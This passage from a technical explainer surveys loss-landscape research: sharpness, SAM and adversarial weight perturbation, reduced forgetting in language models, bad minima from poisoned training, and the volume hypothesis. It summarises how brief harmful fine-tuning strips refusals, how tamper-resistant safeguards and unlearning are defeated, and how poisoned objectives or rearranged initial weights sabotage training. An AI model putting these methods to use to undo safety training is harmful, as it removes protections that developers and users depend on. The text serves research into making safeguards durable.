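3. computes the gradient with both the images and the weights altered;
4. updates the weights with that gradient and removes the perturbation.

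The last two steps are the same as in SAM. AWP adds only about 8% more computation, because adversarial training already needs about eleven gradients per update and AWP adds one more. Taking five or ten gradient steps on the weights instead of one made almost no difference to the result.

Wu and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to five existing methods of training robust classifiers. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a WideResNet classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

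| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, without / with AWP | Robust accuracy, without / with AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.07% / 85.57% | 52.60% / 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% / 85.36% | 53.08% / 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% / 84.43% | 51.10% / 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89% / 88.33% | 54.92% / 57.39% |
| RST (extra unlabelled images) | 89.69% / 88.25% | 59.53% / 60.05% |

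AWP raised robust accuracy by between half a point and about three points at the best checkpoint from each training run, and ordinary accuracy changed little. The gain is larger at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, AWP raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy against a weaker attack from 27.2% to 30.7% at the best checkpoint and from 20.8% to 30.3% at the last one. Much of AWP's benefit therefore comes from preventing a late decline that a developer could partly avoid by stopping training early.

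Random weight changes are a poor substitute for adversarial ones. Wu and colleagues found that random changes flattened the loss only when their norm was at least 60% of the norm of each layer's weights, which also made the network hard to train. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) had a similar effect with changes of 0.5%, over a hundred times smaller. More flattening isn't always better, though. With changes of 2%, AWP produced the flattest loss of all, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

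### Sharpness during robust overfitting

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots along random directions, so they hadn't shown that AWP lowers worst-case sharpness. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it. (Stutz also led the work on training against bit errors described earlier.) They calculated how much the loss on attacked images rises under two kinds of weight change:

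- for average-case sharpness, random changes of up to 50% of the length of each layer's weights;
- for worst-case sharpness, the most harmful change they could find within 0.075%.

The second limit is over 600 times smaller, yet it usually produced the larger rise. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at the end of training. Robust error is the share of attacked images the network misclassifies.

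| Training method | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| With AutoAugment | 47.9% | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
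| With weight clipping | 39.0% | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |

AWP cut worst-case sharpness by more than half, but the remaining rise of 2.68 is still severe for such a small change in the weights. AutoAugment, which only varies the training images, reduced sharpness much more. A network can therefore become less sensitive to adversarial weight changes without being trained against them.

During standard adversarial training, both kinds of sharpness rose as the network began to overfit. Across all the networks, the loss on attacked test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. The lower worst-case correlation fits poorly with the explanation behind AWP, which targets the worst case. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure depends more on the chosen limit, which makes networks harder to compare.

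These correlations don't show that flatness causes robustness. Entropy-SGD, another method that seeks flat regions, produced flatter networks than AWP by both measures, but their robust error was higher. Confidence might also explain part of the correlation, because a network that gives extreme scores has a very high loss when it is wrong, and its loss changes more when its weights move. Early stopping also narrows the differences. It reduced the robust error of standard adversarial training to 54.6%, only one percentage point above AWP's early-stopped result.

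### The rescaling objection

Linking sharpness to performance on new data has a more basic problem. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness can change while the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

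In the toy network, this turns (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). The product is still 1, but the curvature *a*² + *b*² rises from 2 to about 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can raise the largest curvature at almost any minimum of a ReLU network without limit. Another measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, is infinite at every minimum, so it can't distinguish good minima from bad ones.

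One reply is to measure each change relative to the weights. If *a* and *b* may each grow by 1%, their product grows by about 2% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two settings count as equally sharp. Stutz and colleagues therefore limit changes relative to each layer's weights, as AWP does. When they doubled their network's weights in a way that left its predictions unchanged, its largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505, but the plots of its loss under relative changes stayed the same.

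Another reply combines sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees about performance on new data from both quantities together, and argues that simple rescalings which reduce one often increase the other. This makes the combined measure harder to manipulate, though not impossible. SAM's own theoretical justification also includes the size of the weights. It bounds the loss on new data by

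worst loss within ρ on the training data + a term that grows with (length of w)² / ρ²

A network with a very flat loss can have a poor guarantee if its weights are large.

### Does sharpness predict performance on new data?

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested two hypotheses: that flatter networks generally do better on new data, and the weaker claim that at least the very flattest ones do well. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales the permitted change in each weight to that weight's size and so is unaffected by rescaling. Even with this measure, neither hypothesis held in any of their settings.

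- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had either no clear relation to test error or a negative one, with the flattest networks tending to make the most errors.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, flatter networks consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches.
- Among 50 versions of BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. (A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.)

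A plausible explanation for the CLIP result is that fine-tuning with larger steps gave flatter networks but also destroyed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. Sharpness would then reflect the step size, and larger steps can help in one setting and hurt in another. Among 200 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness predicted test error well within groups trained with the same kinds of image variation, but not across all 200.

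Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a very simple model in which theory shows what good solutions look like. Average-case sharpness favours the right solutions when only a few inputs matter, but worst-case sharpness works better when all inputs matter about equally. They conclude that no single measure can work for all data.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that sharpness can increase when a classifier learns a tighter boundary between two classes, even if it classifies new data perfectly. A complicated but correct function may need a sharper minimum than a simple one.

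This is consistent with SAM's lower error rates, because SAM changes training in many ways besides reducing sharpness. Foret and colleagues found that SAM worked better when they computed a separate perturbation for each small group of examples, although their theory concerns a single perturbation for the whole training set.

### Flat networks that only memorize

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest possible networks always do well on new data. Their task uses lists of numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They compared four small networks, each with one hidden layer.

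| Network | Do all the flattest solutions do well on new data? | Does SAM find a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Biases matter in the second row because they let a neuron respond to only one training example. A network can then memorize the data with one neuron per example and output zero for every new input. Wen and colleagues proved that this network can be as flat as any that fits the data. The last row is harder to explain. Flat memorizing solutions exist there too, yet SAM still found good ones, so something besides flatness must lead it to them.

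The calculation in Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, shows how memorizing and general solutions can be equally flat. Harwani uses the same task and builds two networks in which exactly one neuron responds to each training example. Only that neuron's weights affect the output for the example, so only they contribute to the curvature. With *d* numbers per input and a scale *r* for the weights, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is the same for both networks:

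r² + (d + 1) / r²

For 30 numbers per input and *r* = 1, both sums are 32, but the networks' weights differ in size. With 100 training examples, the memorizing network needs 100 neurons, and its squared weights add up to 87,200. The general network needs four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and its squared weights add up to 16. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, therefore favours the general solution, while average-case sharpness is the same for both.

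Harwani then trained small transformers on modular addition, a task known for "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Training with SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorizing. Networks trained with weight decay alone learned the general rule, and adding SAM cut the number of passes through the data they needed by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so computation fell by at most about a factor of two.

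The proposed reason for the speed-up is the stability limit on curvature described earlier, which is 100 for a step size of 0.02. In Harwani's approximation, SAM behaves as if a curvature of λ were λ(1 + γλ), where this γ grows with SAM's budget. If λ is 80 and γ is 0.01, ordinary training can settle at the minimum, but the effective curvature under SAM is 144, which is above the limit, so SAM moves away. SAM can therefore escape a memorizing solution where ordinary gradient descent would stay, once weight decay has shrunk the weights enough.

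Harwani's work challenges *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han et al., 2025), which found that pushing networks towards sharper solutions delays grokking. Harwani's finding that sharp solutions often generalize counts against flatness being necessary for generalization, while the SAM result shows only that flatness isn't sufficient.

### Language models that forget less

The clearest benefit of SAM for language models so far is that they better withstand later changes to their weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 to 150 million weights, using either SAM or AdamW, the usual training algorithm. They then fine-tuned each model on new material and measured how much its loss on the original kind of text rose. According to the earlier curvature formula, this forgetting depends on how far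 fine-tuning moves the weights and on the curvature in that direction. A developer rarely knows the direction in advance, so Watts and colleagues tried lowering curvature in general, and this reduced forgetting. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on computer code, its loss on the original text rose by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after AdamW, with equal performance on the code. The SAM models often had a slightly higher loss before fine-tuning, so comparing losses at that point would often have favoured the AdamW models, which later forgot more.

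The gap between the methods widened with longer training, which fits the earlier finding that models become more sensitive to noise the longer they train. Watts and colleagues also compared models that had the same loss before fine-tuning. Those trained with SAM still forgot less, so SAM's benefit didn't come only from slowing down ordinary training.

SAM also worked when used only late in training. OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before it was trained on 50 billion more. Compared with the standard recipe, using SAM in this later stage reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after quantization to 4 bits. In the small models, larger step sizes gave some of the same protection without requiring a second gradient, as did a shorter period of shrinking steps at the end of training.

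Fine-tuning and quantization are themselves weight changes, so this result follows fairly directly from lower sharpness, unlike the disputed benefit on new data. But Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature guarantees nothing beyond the region where the formula is accurate. They measured general language ability, so their results don't show whether a model's refusals would survive fine-tuning or quantization.

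### Making safety training harder to undo

Ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals, as described earlier. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't prevent such fine-tuning, but can train the model to withstand it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, replaces SAM's single harmful gradient step with a simulated fine-tuning attack:

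minimize λ₁ × (safety loss after the attack) + λ₂ × (ordinary loss before the attack)

The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model to undo its safeguards, computes the gradient of the safety loss on that fine-tuned copy, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

Qi, Wei and colleagues later re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat safeguards that had passed the original tests. The developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before publishing the model, but an attacker can then try many set-ups and needs only one to work.

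*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied SAM to unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as information useful for building weapons. Ordinary unlearning is often easy to reverse by fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples. The paper's method trains the model to keep the knowledge hidden both at its own weights and at the worst nearby point in weight space. This made relearning harder, but longer fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond the region that SAM searched.

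That region appears small compared with how far fine-tuning can move the weights. Watts and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.05. In the Qwen2.5-7B measurements described earlier, fine-tuning on harmful requests moved the weights by 0.071, and fine-tuning on general instructions moved them by as much as 3.14. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it helps explain why low sharpness can make a model more durable without making it tamper-proof.

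After ordinary training, the loss rises steeply in some directions near the final weights, and a single gradient step is enough to find them. Training against these directions makes them less steep within the budget but doesn't remove them, since AWP's worst-case sharpness is 2.68. Bit flips can move the weights much further. The 13 top-bit flips in the earlier example change the weights by a total length of 4.6, about 90 times the budget that Watts and colleagues used.

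## Why does ordinary training not end in bad solutions?

Ordinary training only lowers the loss on the training data. It neither searches for harmful directions in weight space nor defends against them. A bad minimum fits the training data perfectly but does poorly on new data, so its training loss is as low as a good minimum's. Even so, networks trained in the usual way rarely end in a bad minimum. Researchers have made gradient descent reach bad minima, so the reason can't be that they don't exist or can't be reached.

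### Reaching a bad minimum

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, did it by changing only the starting point. They

1. made several copies of every training image, blanked out some random pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label;
2. trained a network on these copies until it had memorized the random labels;
3. used the resulting weights as the start of ordinary training, on the original images with their true labels.

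For step 3 they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They ran it on its own and with three common additions: weight decay, augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images) and momentum (adding most of the previous step to each new one). The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every network in the table labelled practically all of its training images correctly.

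| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD ended in a bad minimum when it started from weights fitted to random labels, and any two of the additions closed nearly all of the gap. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four network architectures on four image datasets. The largest loss of test accuracy was about 40 percentage points, on CIFAR-100, while the loss was smaller for DenseNet-40. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image harmed plain SGD more but barely affected SGD with all three additions.

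The recipe does harm because memorizing random labels gives the starting network very complicated boundaries between classes, and plain SGD leaves much of that complexity in place. The recipe uses the training images but not their true labels, so it does not require searching the real loss for a bad minimum and starting training beside it.

### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between the initial and final weights, divided by the length of the final weights. These are their averages for the same network and images.

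| From | To | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Good minimum, plain SGD | 0.95 |
| Random start | Memorized random labels | 0.87 |
| Random-label start | Bad minimum, plain SGD | 0.21 |
| Random start | Good minimum, all three additions | 3.9 |
| Random-label start | Good minimum, all three additions | 12.4 |

The 0.21 suggests that plain SGD made only a small change, just enough to fit the true labels. Liu and colleagues also conclude from the second row that bad networks lie close to almost every random start, but the distance is nearly as large as the norm of the weights themselves. The measurements support a weaker claim, that bad networks are about as near to a random start as good ones are, relative to the size of their weights. In absolute terms the bad ones are probably farther away, because they tended to have larger weights.

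The figure of 12.4 also exaggerates how far the network moved, because it is a multiple of the length of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. If the final weights have length 1, the random-label start must have a length between 11.4 and 13.4 to be 12.4 away from them. The network therefore moved by about the length of its starting weights. That is still farther than under plain SGD, where it moved by about a fifth of that length, but much of the movement is shrinkage, which does not change the output of a layer followed by batch normalization.

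### Escaping with noisy labels

Plain SGD gets stuck once a network fits every training example, because the gradient of the loss on each one is then practically zero and no batch moves the weights. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) keeps the gradients from vanishing by randomly changing some labels at every step. The network can't memorize these labels because they keep changing, unlike the fixed wrong labels it memorized in the random-label recipe.

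A new random-label start for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit the training images perfectly but had 48% test accuracy. Training then continued without augmentation or weight decay, and each label had a 20% chance of being changed. Test accuracy rose to within 1% of what plain SGD reaches from random initial weights. Label noise closed the gap completely from a second poor start, a network with 76% test accuracy that had been trained by computing every gradient on the whole training set.

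The toy network from the previous section shows why noise moves the weights in a consistent direction. It multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, and the correct output is 1. If the current error is *r* and the step size is *s*, one step changes *a* by −*srb* and *b* by −*sra*. Working out the squares gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − s²r²) × old (a² − b²)

At (2, 0.5) the output is exactly right, so *r* is zero and the weights stay there. With noisy labels, *r* is never zero for long, and every step brings *a* and *b* slightly closer in size, whether the label is too high or too low. If the step size is 0.1 and the error is typically 0.5, the difference between *a*² and *b*² halves about every 280 steps. The weights drift along the valley towards the flatter point (1, 1), as they did under SAM.

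All points in this valley compute the same function, so the toy example provides no evidence about performance on new data. For real networks, Damian and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise behaves approximately as if it were minimizing the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. In their experiments, test accuracy rose as total curvature fell. However, their proof does not cover accuracy, and flatness is an unreliable guide to accuracy in other settings.

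### Initial weights in a harmful order

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, damaged training without any false labels. They drew the initial weights from the usual random distribution and then rearranged them, so that the list of values stayed exactly the same. The attack works on two consecutive layers with ReLU:

1. in the first layer, give half of the neurons the smallest (mostly negative) weights, so that they nearly always output zero;
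2. in the second layer, attach the large positive weights to those silent neurons and the negative weights to the active ones, so that the second layer outputs zero too.

A network with no active neurons passes no gradient back and can't learn. To make the damage less obvious, the attacker shifts the arrangement by a few rows, which leaves a chosen number of neurons working. With only a few working, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, fell from over 90% to slightly more than 50%. Accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits fell from over 98% to about 50%, and a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% to about 50%. Ten working neurons were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, and twelve were enough on Fashion-MNIST.

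The network does poorly because most of it is switched off. This differs from a bad minimum, where the network fits the data in a misleading way. A milder version of the attack left more neurons with some chance of being active. Fully connected networks under this version either failed completely or recovered normal accuracy after longer training.

Random initialization is also extremely unlikely to produce such an arrangement by accident. Grosse and colleagues give the probability for a single matrix. It works out at about one in 10²⁹ for a 10 by 10 matrix in which half the weights are small, and about one in 10³⁰⁰⁸ for a 100 by 100 matrix. Random initialization therefore protects against this failure almost perfectly, unless someone has tampered with the initialization software.

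### The volume explanation

*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed that training avoids bad minima because good minima attract the weights from a much larger region than bad ones, so a random start nearly always leads to a good one. This became known as the volume hypothesis.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, tested it by producing bad minima on purpose and comparing their size with that of good ones. They added a second set of correctly labelled images and rewarded the network for getting them wrong:

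(1 − β) × (loss on the training images) + β × (reversed loss on the extra images)

The reversed loss is minus the logarithm of one minus the probability of the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a reversed loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.01 has a reversed loss of almost zero. With enough weights, gradient descent can bring both parts of the loss close to zero.

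Two ResNets with the same initial weights both reached 100% accuracy on the training images of SVHN, a dataset of photographed street numbers. The ordinary one classified 97.1% of test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. On a simpler task with two interlocking spirals of points, Huang and colleagues started the poisoned training from many stages of an ordinary run. They found a bad minimum near every starting point, with test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run passed all of these minima and finished at 98.5%.

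They then measured the volume of the basin around each minimum by moving from it in 3,000 random directions until the training loss exceeded 0.1. For a network with *n* weights, this volume is proportional to the average of (distance to the edge)ⁿ. On SVHN, the basins around good minima were larger than those around bad minima by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

In a network with many weights, a small difference in the width of two basins makes a very large difference in their volume. With 270,000 weights, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. A random draw would practically never land in the smaller basin, even though the two might look similar on a plot.

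Two further experiments support the idea that the shape of the loss matters more than the training algorithm. Huang and colleagues trained a VGG classifier on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which don't use gradients. All 13 did far better on new images than a linear model with about as many weights as a small ResNet. SGD fitted both the linear model and the ResNet perfectly to the training data, but the linear model scored 49% on new images and the ResNet scored 92%. Huang and colleagues also built a task in which the natural solution, a circle between two rings of points, passes very close to the data. Small changes to the weights would make the classifier get many points wrong, so the good solution was sharp, and SGD failed to find it.

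### Finding networks by guessing

If volume alone determines the outcome, random guessing should do as well as gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this by drawing complete sets of random weights until one classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, the networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

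Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison, and in their experiments the guessed networks did worse on new data. They attribute the conflicting earlier result to how the initial weights and the loss were scaled. Their tests stopped at 32 examples because guessing is only practical for tiny datasets. With two possible labels, a random rule has a one in 2³² chance of fitting 32 examples, or about one in 4 billion, and each further example halves that chance.

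Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to study larger datasets without waiting for a lucky guess. They used small networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, which makes the volume of a region the number of networks in it. A network with 76,000 such weights has 2⁷⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. To estimate how many of them have each combination of training and test accuracy, their program

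1. flips a few weights at random and measures both accuracies;
2. accepts the new network with a probability equal to the estimated count for the old combination divided by that for the new one, or always if the ratio is above 1;
3. raises the estimate for whichever combination it is now in, which makes later visits there less likely.

When the program has visited all combinations about equally often, its estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest runs took over 600 hours. The table shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images, alongside the average result of gradient descent on the same design.

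| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and a different sampling method and found that typical networks with a low training loss often did as well as those trained with SGD. In their view, gradient descent finds unusually good solutions when there is little data, but the typical solution is also good when there is more.

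The gap between random solutions and gradient descent does not always narrow with more data. In a deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Part of any narrowing is also unavoidable, because both methods make fewer errors as data grow. On MNIST, the typical random solution in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Random solutions remained at least 5 points behind full gradient descent in every comparison at 600 images. Nobody knows whether the gap would close at 60,000 images or in networks with ordinary weights.

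These results show that volume explains a lot in such networks, but not everything. A typical network that fits 600 digits classifies 75% of new ones correctly. The training algorithm contributes nothing to this, so the network's design must be responsible. Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is more basic than volume, meaning that many more weight settings compute simple functions than complicated ones. They consider "good solutions have large volume" nearly circular as an explanation, because which solutions are good depends on the choice of test data.

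### The odds of guessing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied a volume estimate to a language model, Pythia-31M, which has 31 million weights. They asked how likely a random draw from the distribution of initial weights would be to land in the region around the trained model where its predictions barely change. Their cut-off was an average difference of 0.01 nats, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The estimated probability is one in

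10^(360,000,000)

or about 12 zeros per weight. So a good language model is in no sense a common thing in weight space. The volume hypothesis only requires that bad models with an equally low training loss are rarer still, and this estimate doesn't compare the two.

Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison with an image classifier that had 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and poisoned another with Huang and colleagues' method. As they had predicted, the poisoned network occupied the smaller region at the end of training. But it had occupied the larger one for much of training, and the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to do clearly worse on the extra images than on ordinary test images.

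Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, the probability that training ends at a given setting of the weights depends only on that setting's loss and its probability under the initial distribution. They think this is probably false for real networks. Liu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that they are right, because the outcome of such a process would not depend on its starting point, and the outcome of plain SGD does. The weaker version applies only to whole basins. A random start is more likely to lead to a large basin, but training that starts inside a small one can stay there. This is compatible with the random-label result, and it makes the random choice of initial weights an essential part of the explanation.

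### Why the volume estimates are shaky

Measuring a region with millions of dimensions along random lines can greatly underestimate its volume. For example, suppose a basin in a million dimensions extends a distance of 1 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the other half. Its volume is that of a ball of radius 0.1, but almost every random line has a component in the narrow directions and reaches the edge at about 0.014. The estimate would be too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude, far more than the difference that Huang and colleagues reported between good and bad minima.

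Scherlis and Belrose found errors of this kind, of millions of orders of magnitude, in the simple method. In one network, a single lucky line dominated the simple estimate. They reduced the errors by sampling more often along directions that are probably flat, but they say the accuracy of their own estimates is unknown. The errors would cancel out in a comparison of good and bad minima if they affected both equally. They won't cancel if the basins have different shapes, and there is no strong reason to expect the shapes to match.

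Several other problems have to do with what "volume" means:

- A weight that doesn't affect the output, such as one attached to a pixel that is always black, can take any value, which makes the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by measuring probability under the initial distribution instead.
- The lines reach only the parts of a basin that lie in a straight line from its centre.
- Rescaling two layers can leave a network's outputs unchanged but alter the distances, as with sharpness.
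- The methods measure one basin at a time. A thousand small basins can matter more than one large one.

Another weakness is that the bad minima come from poisoned training, which forces a network to misclassify specific images. This may require unusually contorted decision boundaries, and therefore unusually small basins. Bad minima that arise with less forcing might have larger basins.

### Good solutions that training misses

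Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, made the comparison with better networks instead of worse ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could have found it. It classifies about 98% of test images correctly, compared with about 67% for a network of the same design trained on only the 60 images.

When Fan and colleagues measured both networks' basins using the loss on the 60 images, the better network had the smaller basin. The same was true for CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, at every dataset size they tried. Poisoned networks also nearly always had smaller basins, even when only 3% of the training data was poisoned. So most small basins seem to belong to poor solutions and a few to excellent ones, and training misses both kinds.

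This supports the idea that training favours basins with large volume, but undermines the idea that larger basins contain better solutions. On a small dataset, the largest basins belong to mediocre solutions. More data helps because the new examples raise the loss of those solutions, which eliminates their basins and leaves those of better networks. Adding data also makes all the basins smaller. For a simple network on MNIST, ten times as much data reduced the estimated width of the basin that training found by about a third.

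The spirals and modular arithmetic tasks didn't follow the pattern. With enough data, training on them sometimes found smaller minima than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of the same kind could together fill more space than the few large ones. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because there could always be more small basins nearby that weren't counted. In modular arithmetic, the volume also shrank steadily while test accuracy rose, so the network moved from a larger basin to a smaller one during training.

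### What the step size rules out

Another explanation is based on how gradient descent moves rather than on how much of weight space each solution occupies. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature in any direction exceeds 2 divided by the step size, or 200 for a step size of 0.01. At a curvature of 250, a deviation of 0.001 from the minimum grows to over 3 within 20 steps, unless the weights first reach a region where the curvature is lower.

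Training therefore can never finish in a very sharp minimum, good or bad, however low its loss. The largest curvature tends to rise to the limit and hover there, a behavior called the edge of stability, so the sharpness of a finished network depends partly on the developer's choice of step size. Halving the step size from 0.01 to 0.005 doubles the limit from 200 to 400, which lets training settle in minima that were unstable before.

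Noise adds a pressure below the limit. In Damian and colleagues' theory, label noise penalizes each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian by an amount proportional to

−(1 / 2s) × ln(1 − sλ/2)

where *s* is the step size. At a step size of 0.01 the penalty compares as follows with λ/4, its value for very small steps.

| Curvature | 20 | 100 | 180 | 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at step size 0.01 | 5.3 | 35 | 115 | 230 |
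| Penalty for very small steps | 5 | 25 | 45 | 49.5 |

The penalty grows without bound as the curvature approaches 200, so large steps discourage the sharpest directions much more than the rest. Its overall strength is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size, which fits the common experience that large steps and small batches improve performance on new data.

The limit can't be the whole answer, because it excludes only sharp minima, and the memorizing networks described in the previous section were as flat as good ones. Liu and colleagues also found that plain SGD finished close to its bad start, even though they used a step size of 0.1 for the first 150 passes through the data, which puts the limit at 20. Either the curvature near that start was already below the limit, or SGD moved the network to a flatter solution nearby that was just as bad.

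### Regularization during training

Liu and colleagues instead conclude from their experiment that regularization, such as augmentation and weight decay, changes the loss far away from any solution, and so affects which solutions training can find. Developers usually think of regularization only as a way of choosing between solutions that fit equally well.

Data augmentation could steer training away from bad solutions. A network that has memorized individual images gets many of them wrong once they are shifted or flipped, so its loss rises again and the gradient pushes it away from the memorized solution. Weight decay has a similar effect on a network that needs large weights for its complicated decision boundaries, because it keeps shrinking those weights until the network no longer fits the training data.

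Momentum doesn't fit this account as well. It adds no penalty of its own, yet by itself it raised accuracy from the random-label start from 56.0% to 89.0%, almost the same as from a random start. In Damian and colleagues' theory, momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 makes the implicit penalty from label noise ten times as strong. It might amplify the ordinary noise from small batches in a similar way, which could explain the improvement. The curvature limit can't explain it, since momentum at this setting raises the limit from 200 to 380 when the step size is 0.01.

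The same table shows that regularization is only part of the explanation. From a random start, plain SGD without regularization reached 84.8%, far above a 56% solution, and regularization added about ten points. Developers need regularization, noise or momentum mainly to escape a bad starting point, and ordinary random weights are not a bad starting point.

### What it took to reach a bad solution

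No single explanation covers all of these results, but they fit together reasonably well. The design of the network makes simple functions common, so a random start tends to lie near decent solutions. Noise and regularization move the weights away from many of the remaining poor solutions. How much each factor contributes seems to vary with the amount of data, the step size and the task.

Huang and colleagues found a bad solution close to every stage of training they checked, and Liu and colleagues could turn random starting weights into ones that led to bad solutions on every combination of network and dataset they tried. But in each case the researchers pushed training toward the bad solution, either with an objective that rewarded wrong answers or with starting weights that had already memorized nonsense. The backdoors described earlier also came from a deliberate push. The experiments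 on bad minima used small image classifiers and toy tasks, so it is less certain that language models have bad minima equally close by.

Scarce data is the main exception. A network trained normally on 60 MNIST images gets a third of new digits wrong, because 60 images don't contain enough information to favour a better solution.

By changing the share of poisoned examples in training, Huang and colleagues could produce networks with many different levels of test accuracy, all with over 99.5% accuracy on the training data. Solutions on the spirals therefore ranged continuously from good to bad, and a larger share of poisoned examples led to a worse network.

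## What does this imply for arguments about AI alignment?

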